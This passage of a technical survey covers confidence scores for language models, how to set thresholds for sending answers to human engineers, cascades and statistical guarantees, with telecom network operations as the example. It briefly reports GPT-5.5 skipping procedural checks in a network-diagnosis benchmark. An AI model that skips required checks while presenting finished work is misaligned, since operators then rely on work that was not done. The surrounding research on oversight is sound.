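Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better confidence score for telecom questions in *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*. They used Google's open Gemma 3 model in three sizes, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their multiple-choice questions came from three tests in the GSMA's suite: TeleQnA on general telecom knowledge, ORANBench on specifications for open radio networks, and srsRANBench on the code of an open-source base station.

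When the models rated their own answers from 1 to 5 in the same run, nearly every answer got a 4 or 5, right or wrong. The twin-pass method separates answering from rating:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought (the "CoT" of the title).
2. A new prompt gives the same model the question, the answer and the reasoning, but not the correct answer. It asks for one or two technical assumptions behind the reasoning, a check that they lead to the answer, and a score from 1 to 5.
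3. The system repeats the second step several times and averages the scores.

| Test | Model size | Questions | Answers right | Calibration error, one pass | Calibration error, twin-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 4B | 1,000 | 68.5% | 0.400 | 0.108 |
| TeleQnA | 12B | 10,000 | 68.5% | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| TeleQnA | 27B | 1,000 | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.172 |
| ORANBench | 4B | 150 | 69.3% | 0.800 | 0.093 |
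| ORANBench | 12B | 1,500 | 67.7% | 0.318 | 0.249 |
| ORANBench | 27B | 150 | 74.7% | 0.252 | 0.208 |
| srsRANBench | 4B | 150 | 85.3% | 0.147 | 0.108 |
| srsRANBench | 12B | 1,502 | 80.4% | 0.191 | 0.107 |
| srsRANBench | 27B | 150 | 75.3% | 0.243 | 0.168 |

Calibration improved in all nine comparisons. The paper's headline result is a reduction in calibration error of up to 88%, but that comes from the 4B model on 150 ORANBench questions, where the starting error of 0.800 is hard to believe. If nearly all the confidence scores are 4 or 5 and 69% of the answers are right, the error should be about 0.3. The 12B model answered ten times as many questions, and its error fell by 22% on two of the tests and 44% on the third.

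Saenko and colleagues then recommend what to do with each range of scores. The last row of this table shows their pooled results for all the answers, for comparison.

| Average score | Recommendation | 12B answers right | 27B answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5.0 | Accept without human review | 73% | 78% |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | Consider retrieving more documents | 65% | 71% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Retrieve more documents | 59% | 66% |
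| Below 3.0 | Discard or send to an engineer | 44% at most | 60% at most |
| All answers | – | 70% | 74% |

Answers in the top range are only three or four percentage points more accurate than the full set of answers. Automating that range would give an error rate of 27% for the 12B model and 22% for the 27B model, which is far too high for answers that skip review. The 4B model never reached the top range when it rated its own answers. The study doesn't report AUROC, but these figures suggest that the twin-pass score has much better calibration than ranking ability.

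One of the published examples also shows a weakness of having a model check itself. When asked what CSAT stands for, the model invented a phrase and rated its answer 5. The second pass cut the score to 1.66 on the grounds that CSAT means customer satisfaction and isn't a term in cellular networks. But in cellular networks CSAT stands for carrier-sensing adaptive transmission, a way for mobile networks to share frequencies with Wi-Fi. The check correctly lowered the score, but its reasoning was wrong and would have lowered the score of the right answer too.

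### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, often trying alternatives and going back over mistakes. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning version did better on every confidence measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, one reasoning model had a calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for its counterpart, although both got about 72% right. Calibration improved as the chain of reasoning went on, and got worse when the researchers removed the alternatives and backtracking. But on hard questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models' confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.59.

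More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration further. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models and found that they often gave confidence above 85% for wrong answers and became more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Having a model look for flaws in its own reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6 to 21 percentage points as its reasoning allowance increased from zero to 384 tokens. However, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with several solutions. These findings don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who compared models with and without reasoning rather than different amounts of it.

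Later studies are just as mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which on average stated 88% confidence and answered 79% of questions correctly. On one task, guessing a person's age at death within a given margin, the reasoning models had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. With the narrowest margin, the models put their chance of being right at 34%, when it was about 10%. This is a problem for deferral, because experts most need to see the hard cases.

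In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.19 it would have scored by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was less reliable afterward, with its calibration error rising from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70. Software also can't simply search the reasoning for expressions of doubt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers 15 models, finds that training for longer reasoning produces more of these expressions, but that they often fail to predict errors.

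An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that stated confidence is unreliable because a high number mainly indicates that the model will stick to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence, then later chose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 of AUROC on average. The same was true in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models.

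In the non-reasoning models Kumaran tested, token probabilities ranked answers by likely correctness better than stated confidence did, but this didn't hold consistently in the reasoning models. Agreement between runs may be a better signal for reasoning models. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, agreement was the best-calibrated signal in 13 of 16 settings with reasoning, while token probability was best in 13 of 16 without. A reasoning model run several times per question looks like a sensible starting point for an operator. But the evidence comes mostly from trivia, exams and puzzles, so the operator would need to test the agreement score on past faults in its own network.

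### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's score ignores the expert, who may also struggle with the cases that the model finds hard. Learning to defer trains a router, a separate piece of software that estimates how likely each of them is to be wrong on a given case. In the version by Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, a mistake by the model costs 1, a mistake by the expert costs α, and asking the expert costs β. The best rule is to defer when

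P(model wrong) > α × P(expert wrong) + β

With α = 1 and β = 0.05, two invented faults would go like this:

| Fault | Model wrong | Expert wrong | Expected cost of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent radio interference | 20% | 18% | 0.23 | Keep the model's answer |
| Mistake in a customer's settings | 15% | 2% | 0.07 | Defer |

A threshold that deferred only one of these would pick the interference, where the expert hardly helps.

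To estimate the expert's chance of being wrong, the router needs records of experts' past decisions as well as the correct answers, because the correct answers alone don't show which faults engineers tend to miss. Standard training needs every expert's answer on every training case, as DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues note in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). Experts in Yan and colleagues' benchmark took 40 to 60 minutes per diagnosis. At that rate, having five engineers each diagnose 1,000 past faults would take about 4,200 hours in total. DeSalvo and colleagues' method asks at most one expert about each case, which would cut the total to about 830 hours. In their experiments, it was as accurate as standard training.

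Ordinary repair tickets are poor evidence of how accurate engineers are. They usually record one engineer's decision without independent confirmation of the cause, and they cover only faults that reached an engineer. Once a system automates the easy cases, the tickets contain no information about how well people would have handled them. Montreuil and colleagues avoided this problem by using other models as the experts, so their results support routing between models much more strongly than routing to engineers.

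### Confident errors and outside checks

A confidence threshold misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered questions that required facts from several invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above, and 21 were wrong, so a threshold of 90 would have caught none of the errors. When Sánchez added irrelevant files, 72% of the wrong answers across six models had a stated confidence of at least 80. That share falls to about half after correcting the automatic marking, which had rejected some right answers. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times.

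Comparing a model's answers across repeated runs won't reveal a mistake it makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A model from another company is a better check, but less independent than it seems. Sánchez found that six models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs, or 0.21 with corrected marking.

An outside check uses evidence other than a model's opinion. For a question about a standard, software can require the answer to cite a specific clause. An engineer can then read the clause to see whether it supports the claim, since a model can cite a real clause that doesn't. For a configuration, a rule validator can confirm that each setting is within its permitted range and that no two devices share an address. A simulated network, or an emulated one like Liu and colleagues', also shows what the change does. The system can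 reject a draft that fails a check, even if its confidence score is 0.99.

Passing a check guarantees only what the check covers. In Khaitan and colleagues' mathematical experiment, software verified every proof, but two of the 11 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced after its forecasts were correct for the problem as written and didn't solve the problem mathematicians had in mind. In one, the written version allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. Similarly, if a network rule requires only that no cell exceed 80% load, a configuration that meets the limit by turning new callers away will pass.

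Khaitan and colleagues guarded against mismatches by having one model translate the formal statement back into plain English and another compare it with the original. An operator could do the same with a draft configuration and the engineer's request, although the check would again depend on a model's judgement. Simulations may also rely on an outdated copy of the network. If the inventory still lists a backup link that a crew removed last month, the simulation will send traffic over it, and a model that read the same inventory will have made the same mistake. A fresh reading from the equipment would expose both errors.

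## Where should the threshold lie when human review costs money?

An operator with a useful confidence score still has to choose a threshold. Raising it takes more of the engineers' time and lowering it usually lets more mistakes through, so the best setting depends on how much that time and those mistakes cost. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard answer to C. K. Chow, who worked it out in the 1950s for machines that read characters and could reject the ones they didn't recognise.

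### Chow's rule

The rule compares the expected cost of using an output with the expected cost of sending it to a human expert. Let *p* be the chance that the output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *r* the cost of a review and *a* the reviewer accuracy. Using the output costs (1 − p)L on average. Deferring costs r + (1 − a)L, because the operator pays for the review and the expert is sometimes wrong too. Deferring is cheaper when

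r + (1 − a)L < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

p < a − r/L

The threshold is therefore a − r/L. In the classic version the reviewer makes no mistakes, so *a* is 1. This is the rule for learning to defer from the previous section, with α = 1, β = r/L and an expert who is equally accurate on every case.

Suppose a review costs $50. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.90 if an error costs $500 and 0.999 if it costs $50,000. With a reviewer who is right 98% of the time, the threshold for the $50,000 error falls to 0.979.

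| Loss from an error | Reviewer always right | Right 98% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| $5,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| $50,000 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.899 | 0.799 |
| $500,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9799 | 0.8999 | 0.7999 |

If the reviewer can make mistakes, the threshold can't rise above the reviewer's accuracy, however large the loss from an error. If an error would cost $50,000, using an output with a 99% chance of being right costs $500 on average. Sending it to the expert who is right 98% of the time costs $50 for the review and an average of $1,000 for the expert's mistakes. For outputs with a 97.9% to 98% chance of being right, the expert would prevent a few errors but not enough to pay for the review, and above 98% the expert would add errors.

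When the stakes are high, an operator may gain more from improving the review than from raising the threshold. If a second engineer costs another $50 and raises review accuracy from 98% to 99.5%, the expected cost of deferring a $50,000 decision falls from $1,050 to $350, but for a $500 decision it rises from $60 to $102.50.

### When the expert checks the model's draft

The rule assumes that the expert decides in place of the model, so the expert can replace a right output with a wrong one. The calculation is different when an engineer instead approves or refuses a change the model has drafted.

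Let *d* be the share of wrong drafts that the engineer catches. If the engineer never refuses a right draft, and a refused draft does no harm, the review saves (1 − p)dL on average and costs *r*. It is worth doing when

p < 1 − r/(dL)

With a $50 review, a $50,000 loss and an engineer who catches four out of five wrong drafts, the threshold is 0.99875. That is higher than the 0.979 for an expert who answers from scratch and is right 98% of the time, because this engineer can only remove errors. Real approvers also refuse some good drafts. If they refuse 2% of them and each of these refusals costs $500 in delay, the threshold falls to 0.9985.

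This supports the rule that a person should approve certain actions whatever the model's confidence. If a wrong change to the core network would cost $5 million, the same engineer is worth consulting unless the model's chance of being right is above 0.99998, and no operator has enough past cases to verify a score that precisely. The argument fails if the engineer approves everything, because *d* is then zero and the $50 review prevents no errors.

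### The score has to be a real probability

In Chow's rule, *p* is the actual chance that the output is right, and a raw confidence score may be well above it. The ten invented diagnoses from the first section show this gap. If a review costs $50, an error costs $500 and the expert is right nine times in ten, each deferred case costs $100 on average.

| Threshold | Cases deferred | Cost of automated errors | Cost of deferred cases | Total |
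|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 0.60 | 2 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| 0.75 | 4 | $500 | $400 | $900 |
| 0.90 | 6 | $500 | $600 | $1,100 |
| 0.92 | 7 | $0 | $700 | $700 |
| 0.99 | 10 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.80, which defers the same four cases as 0.75 and costs $900. The cheapest threshold is 0.92, but the rule gives a lower one because the scores are too high on average. An operator can correct the scores before applying the rule, or choose the threshold that would have cost least on past cases. The second method needs far more than ten cases, because here the choice of 0.92 depends entirely on one wrong diagnosis that scored 0.91.

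By the same rule, a review breaks even when a wrong answer costs r/(a − p). Saenko and colleagues recommend accepting telecom answers in the top range of confidence without review, although even their largest model got only 78% of those right. If a perfect reviewer charges $50 per answer, following that recommendation saves money only when a wrong answer costs less than about $230. A wrong definition of an acronym probably costs less than that, but an error that sends a technician to the wrong site could easily cost more.

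### Which costs move the threshold most

The cost of a review is mostly engineers' time. If an hour costs the operator $60, a diagnosis that takes as long as those in Yan and colleagues' benchmark costs $40 to $60, while a five-minute approval costs $5. The loss from an error varies much more, from a few minutes of an engineer's time to a regional outage.

The table starts from a $50 review, a $5,000 loss and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, which give a threshold of 0.94. Each row changes one figure. The ranges are assumptions, and an operator would replace them with its own.

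| What changes | Range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accuracy | 80% to 99% | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| Loss from an error | $500 to $500,000 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Cost of a review | $5 to $100 | 0.95 to 0.93 |
| Cost of the model's answer | $0.01 to $10 | 0.94 throughout |

Reviewer accuracy matters most here, and it is probably the figure operators know least about. The size of the loss affects the threshold most when it is close to the cost of a review. Raising the loss from $500 to $5,000 moves the threshold by nine percentage points, but raising it from $5,000 to $500,000 moves the threshold by only one.

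The price of the model's answer doesn't affect the threshold, because the operator has already paid it by the time the system decides whether to defer. The price does matter when the operator chooses a model. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models by putting a dollar price on errors, delays and unanswered questions. On complex problem-solving tasks, reasoning models were worth their higher price once a mistake cost as little as one cent, if speed didn't matter. Almost any mistake in a network costs more than a cent, so an operator has little reason to save money on the model unless it needs a fast answer.

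Delay can matter more than wages. If a fault costs $10 a minute while it lasts and an engineer takes half an hour to respond, the real cost of a $50 review is $350. With a perfect reviewer and a $500 loss, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.30. (How long an engineer takes depends on how many other cases are waiting.)

Rare disasters are the hardest part of estimating the average loss from a wrong change. Suppose that 99 wrong changes in 100 cost $500 each and one causes an outage that costs $500,000. The average loss is then about $5,500, and the threshold with a perfect reviewer is 0.991. An operator whose records contain only the $500 mistakes would set the threshold at 0.90 and automate many changes that a person should have reviewed.

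### Cascades with a human at the end

A cascade has several thresholds to set, because each model needs its own. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, set them all together by minimising one quantity:

risk = P(wrong answer reaches the user) + λc × computing cost + λa × P(a human answers)

The weights λc and λa express the two costs as fractions of the cost of an error. As in Hou and colleagues' design, the human expert is always right.

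Their system works like this:

1. The small model answers the question.
2. Either the small model or the large one scores the answer with a variant of P(True), the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. A statistical model fitted to about 100 questions with known answers converts this score into a calibrated confidence. It also gives an uncertainty, which measures how far that confidence could be off.
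4. If confidence is high and uncertainty is low, the small model's answer stands. If confidence is low, the large model answers, and its answer stands if its own uncertainty is low enough.
5. Otherwise the question goes to a human expert.

Hou and colleagues' telecom cascade sends questions almost the opposite way from Fanconi and van der Schaar's design, because the two define uncertainty differently. In the telecom cascade, uncertainty suggests missing knowledge, so the question goes to the larger model. For Fanconi and van der Schaar, it means that the confidence score itself is unreliable, so the question goes to a person.

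The experiments used pairs of small open models, such as Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on school science questions and medical exams. The main measure was the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing, compared with using the large model every time. When the large Llama model scored the small one's answers, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit on the easier science questions and 38% more on the harder ones, but showed no clear gain on either medical exam. When the small model scored its own answers, there was no clear gain on any of the four tests. A weak model's scores of its own answers seem to be a poor guide to when it needs help.

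In a second experiment, the system adjusted its thresholds as it went, using the correct answers to the questions it had passed to a simulated human. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total risk than either model alone on three of the four tests. On the fourth, a US medical licensing exam, the result was unclear.

Fanconi and van der Schaar set λa to 0.1, so a human answer costs a tenth as much as an error. Under Chow's rule that gives a threshold of 0.90, the same as for a $50 review and a $500 loss. With a $50,000 loss, λa would be 0.001, and the experiments don't test values near that. Another weakness for telecom use is that the learning method gets feedback only on cases it defers, so it can't learn from confident mistakes it lets through. An operator could fix this by also sending a random sample of the automated cases to an engineer.

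Small and large models often fail on the same questions, so trying the large model after the small one can be wasteful. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger and Liu (2025) let the small model decline a question outright instead of always passing it to the large model. Averaged over six benchmarks, this cut computing cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the share of unanswered questions rose by 4.1%. A 13% saving on model calls is worth very little to an operator if each unanswered question then takes an engineer 50 minutes, so the reduction in errors is the better reason to consider early abstention.

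*CascadeDebate* (Chang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead spends more on computing to save human time. When a model is unsure, several agents discuss the question before the system decides whether to escalate it to a person. That makes sense at current prices, since even a long discussion between models costs less than an hour of an engineer's time. But if the agents share a blind spot, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the question won't reach the person who would have caught the error.

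### Meeting a reliability target at the lowest cost

Many organisations can't put a price on an error but can say how many they will accept. Chatrath and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that sells AI evaluation services, and published their method, READY, in September 2026. It looks for the cheapest threshold that meets a chosen reliability, which is one minus the overall error rate:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of automated cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

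cost per case = cost of running the agent + (1 − coverage) × cost of a review

If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

A threshold may look good on past cases by luck, as 0.92 did in the ten-case example. Chatrath and colleagues therefore split their cases in half, choose the threshold on one half, aiming five percentage points above the target, and test it unchanged on the other. It passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reaches the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with the five-point margin and 46% passed without it.

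The study tested the method on 750 clinical audits with 16 AI systems. In a typical audit, the agent reads an intensive-care patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that the data are missing or medically ambiguous, and it gives its confidence. The method accepts confident verdicts and would send the rest to a clinician. No clinician reviewed those cases in the test, and the study instead assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

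On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. If each review cost $50 (the study gives no dollar figures), using Sonnet 5 would save $4,800 per thousand cases. The study's explanation is that Sonnet 5's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601.

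The comparison is less clean than it looks. The two systems were nearly tied only on the first half. The results by type of verdict imply that on the second half Sonnet 5 was right 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 69%. Both also overshot the target by a wide margin, reaching reliabilities of 85.6% and 82.8%, so neither figure is the least review that would have been enough for 76%. And the gap depends heavily on the assumed reviewer accuracy:

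| Assumed reviewer accuracy | GPT-5.4, cases reviewed | Sonnet 5, cases reviewed | Average over all systems and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

With perfect reviewers the gap almost disappears. There is better evidence for the broader point that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the confidence score.

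The table also shows that a less accurate reviewer gets fewer cases under Chow's rule, because each review is worth less, but more cases under a fixed target, because the system needs more reviews to make up the same shortfall. An operator that sets a target without measuring its reviewers' accuracy could send most of its work to people who aren't much better than the model. Overall reliability can't exceed both the reviewers' accuracy and the model's accuracy on the cases it handles alone, so at 90% reviewer accuracy these systems could not exceed 90%.

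Two other systems failed. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% on the second half, but its lower bound of 72.5% was too low to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across all 750 audits, which left few places to put a threshold. The only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried a cruder policy that sent every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict to a clinician, whatever its confidence, and used a threshold for the rest. They expected it to waste reviews, but it needed slightly fewer on average (48.9% of cases against 53.0%) because those verdicts were right only about half the time. A telecom operator might find a similar pattern by checking which kinds of diagnosis its model usually gets wrong.

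A stricter definition of success increases the cost of human review. About 22% of the runs had a serious flaw in procedure, though some of those runs still reached a correct verdict. When such runs counted as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The same problem occurs in network diagnosis, where GPT-5.5 skipped checks in Yan and colleagues' benchmark.

A reliability target always implicitly sets a price on errors. With Claude Opus 5, raising the target from 71% to 76% added 216 reviews per thousand cases and prevented about 80 errors. Raising it from 76% to 80% added 155 more reviews and prevented about 32 more errors. At $50 a review, the first increase costs about $135 per error prevented and the second about $240. An organisation that would pay $200 to avoid an error should therefore stop at 76%, while one whose errors cost $5,000 each should set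 its target well above 80%.

Counting errors also gives a wrong acronym the same weight as a regional outage. READY's optional limit on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases would address this, but the clinical study doesn't use it. With 375 cases, an estimate of the average loss in the worst 1% would depend on three or four of them.

### When the number of reviews is fixed

A network operations centre pays a set number of engineers per shift, whatever the model's confidence, so the practical problem is which cases they should review first. Starting with the lowest-confidence cases, the obvious order, can fill an engineer's day with cases that nobody can fix.

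Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, a September paper from the Korean company Tynapse, rank answers by a different score:

review value = chance the answer is wrong × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review

In this scheme, a wrong number has an ease of correction of 1.00, because the reviewer can copy the right one from the source. A claim that overstates the scope of a finding gets 0.09, because the source may not show exactly how to reword it. If the overstated claim has a 90% chance of being wrong and a severity of 2, its review value is 0.16. A number with a 60% chance of being wrong and a severity of 1 has a review value of 0.60, so the reviewer checks it first.

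They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. The budget allowed 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers.

| Result with 144 reviews | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Repairable errors reviewed | about 43 | about 102 |
| Errors remaining after repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |
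| Remaining errors, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

With 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking would miss 216 of the 360 errors, and both rankings came close to that limit. Ranking by review value found more than twice as many errors that a reviewer could repair as the other ranking did, but it left more of the serious errors and all of the overstated claims unreviewed.

The benefit comes partly from the test's design, because Park and colleagues chose the ease-of-correction values by hand for each type of error, and whether an error counts as repairable also depends largely on its type. When they raised the underlying estimates by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, and 88.8% of errors remained, compared with 88.1% when ranking by risk. The test also involved no human reviewers and used five error types, which real errors don't fit neatly.

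The results also apply better to written answers than to network changes, where blocking a dangerous configuration often provides most of the benefit of review. The measure counts only corrected errors, so an engineer who blocks such a configuration without knowing the right one would get no credit.

Chow's reasoning gives a ranking that avoids this problem. A review reduces the expected loss by (a − p)L, so an engineer with limited time should look for the largest reduction per minute. Four invented cases show how it works when one engineer has an hour:

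| Case | Model right | Expert right | Loss from an error | Minutes needed | Loss avoided | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent interference | 60% | 65% | $2,000 | 60 | $100 | $1.70 |
| Change to a main fibre route | 90% | 98% | $20,000 | 20 | $1,600 | $80 |
| Customer's router settings | 70% | 95% | $1,000 | 10 | $250 | $25 |
| Fault at a busy site | 80% | 95% | $5,000 | 40 | $750 | $19 |

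If the engineer starts with the lowest-confidence case, the interference takes the whole hour and reviewing it avoids $100 of expected loss. If the engineer ranks cases by loss avoided per minute, reviewing the fibre route and the router settings avoids $1,850 and leaves half an hour, which isn't enough for the busy site. The best choice is to review the fibre route and the busy site, which takes exactly an hour and avoids $2,350. Park and colleagues note that when reviews take different amounts of time, ranking is only an approximation, and finding the best set means comparing combinations. The approximation is usually close when there are many short reviews, but when there are a few long ones, as in fault diagnosis, it is worth having software compare the combinations.

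## Can a threshold be guaranteed to keep errors below a limit?

No method can guarantee that a threshold chosen from past cases will keep errors below a limit on future cases. But if the future cases resemble the past ones, an operator can choose a threshold that has, say, a 95% chance of doing so.

### Why a threshold that looked safe can fail

Suppose a threshold has a long-run error rate of 35%, and the limit is 30%. A calibration set of 100 cases will still show 30 errors or fewer about 17% of the time, making the threshold look safe. Trying several thresholds increases the risk of accepting a bad one. If five thresholds all had a long-run error rate of 35% and the operator tested each on its own 100 cases, the chance that at least one would look safe is about 60%.

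*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested how often a threshold chosen on calibration cases also meets its target on new ones. Language models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and each of 1,000 runs used 500 randomly drawn calibration cases. One method chose the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's agreement with people reached the target on the calibration cases. On new cases, it met a 90% target for summaries in only 47.5% of runs and an 85% target for chatbot replies in 54.4%. These results are roughly what one should expect, because a threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration cases is about as likely to miss it on new cases as to meet it.

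The obvious remedy is a safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues used their judgement to choose a margin of five percentage points, which they added to their target. One can also calculate the margin from the number of calibration cases.

### Learn-then-test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The user sets α, the limit on the error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that breaks the limit. The method assumes that each candidate threshold has an error rate above α and approves it only if the calibration cases give strong evidence against that.

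For *E* errors in *n* cases, the p-value is the chance of seeing *E* or fewer errors in *n* independent cases if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p-value means that an unsafe threshold would rarely result in so few errors.

Here are five invented thresholds, tested on 100 cases with an error limit of 10% and δ = 0.05. Deferred cases count as correct, so lowering the threshold never reduces the number of errors.

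| Threshold | Errors | p-value | Tested in order, pass at 0.05 | Tested separately, pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0003 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.008 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.024 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.80 | 7 | 0.21 | Fail, stop | Fail |
| 0.75 | 9 | 0.45 | Not tested | Fail |

The threshold of 0.80 fails even though its observed error rate is 7%, because a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would show an observed rate that low about one time in five.

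The last two columns show two ways to correct for repeated tests. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so each of the five thresholds needs a p-value of at most 0.01. It works for any set of tests but becomes very strict when there are hundreds. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ for each test. The operator chooses an order before looking at the results, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. The operator can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Testing can also start from several points in the order if δ is divided among them.

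Jung and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing for a cascade of three judges, the small Mistral-7B followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Each judge imitated several human annotators, and its confidence depended on how much the imitations agreed. With δ set at 10%, the cascade met its target in 90.8% of runs on summaries and 91.0% on chatbot replies. It judged 55.7% of the summary pairs, slightly fewer than the 57.7% that GPT-4 judged with the unreliable threshold. The guarantee covers agreement with people only on the pairs that the cascade judges, not on those it leaves unjudged.

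### How the telecom cascade sets its thresholds

Hou and colleagues applied this method to telecom questions. Their paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Communications* in June 2026, after a first version in December 2025. They modified the cascade of Fanconi and van der Schaar, which does not guarantee that errors stay below a limit, and used learn-then-test to set its thresholds.

Hou and colleagues compute each model's confidence and uncertainty scores in two ways. When they can access the model's internals, they replace its final layer with many slightly different versions, fitted to 100 separate questions. Confidence is the probability of the most likely option, averaged over the versions. Uncertainty is the average squared gap between each version's top probability and that confidence. When they can't access the internals, they ask the model how likely its answer is to be right,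 using ten different prompts. The mean of the ten ratings is the confidence, and their variance is the uncertainty.

Two thresholds control the routing, and both models share them. Uncertainty has to be below ε, and confidence has to be above λ.

| Small model's uncertainty | Small model's confidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below ε | Above λ | The system uses the small model's answer |
| Below ε | λ or lower | An expert answers |
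| ε or higher | Any | The cloud model takes the question. The system uses its answer if it passes both tests, and otherwise an expert answers |

Choosing ε and λ takes five steps:

1. List the candidates. By default there are five values of ε and 100 of λ, which make 500 pairs.
2. For each value of ε, start with λ = 1, where every question goes to an expert, and lower λ one step at a time. This gives five chains of tests.
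3. At each step, find the share of wrong outcomes among the *N* calibration cases, R̂, and compute the p-value exp(−2N(α − R̂)²). If R̂ is above α, the p-value is 1.
4. Approve the pair if the p-value is at most δ/5, and end the chain at the first failure.
5. Of all the approved pairs, use the one with the lowest cost on the calibration cases. If there are none, send everything to experts.

The formula in step 3 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. The order in step 2 works because raising λ only moves questions to experts, whose answers count as right, so the error rate can't go up. Raising ε can raise or lower the error rate, because it keeps more questions away from the cloud model, and some of those go to an expert while others get a wrong answer from the small model. Each value of ε therefore needs its own chain, and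 the five chains have to share δ.

Each chain has at most a δ/5 chance of approving an unsafe pair, so the chance that any of the five does is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every approved pair keeps the overall error rate within α. Because this guarantee covers all the approved pairs at once, it still holds when the cheapest is chosen. It also holds if the two scores are poor, but the system then defers more questions than it needs to.

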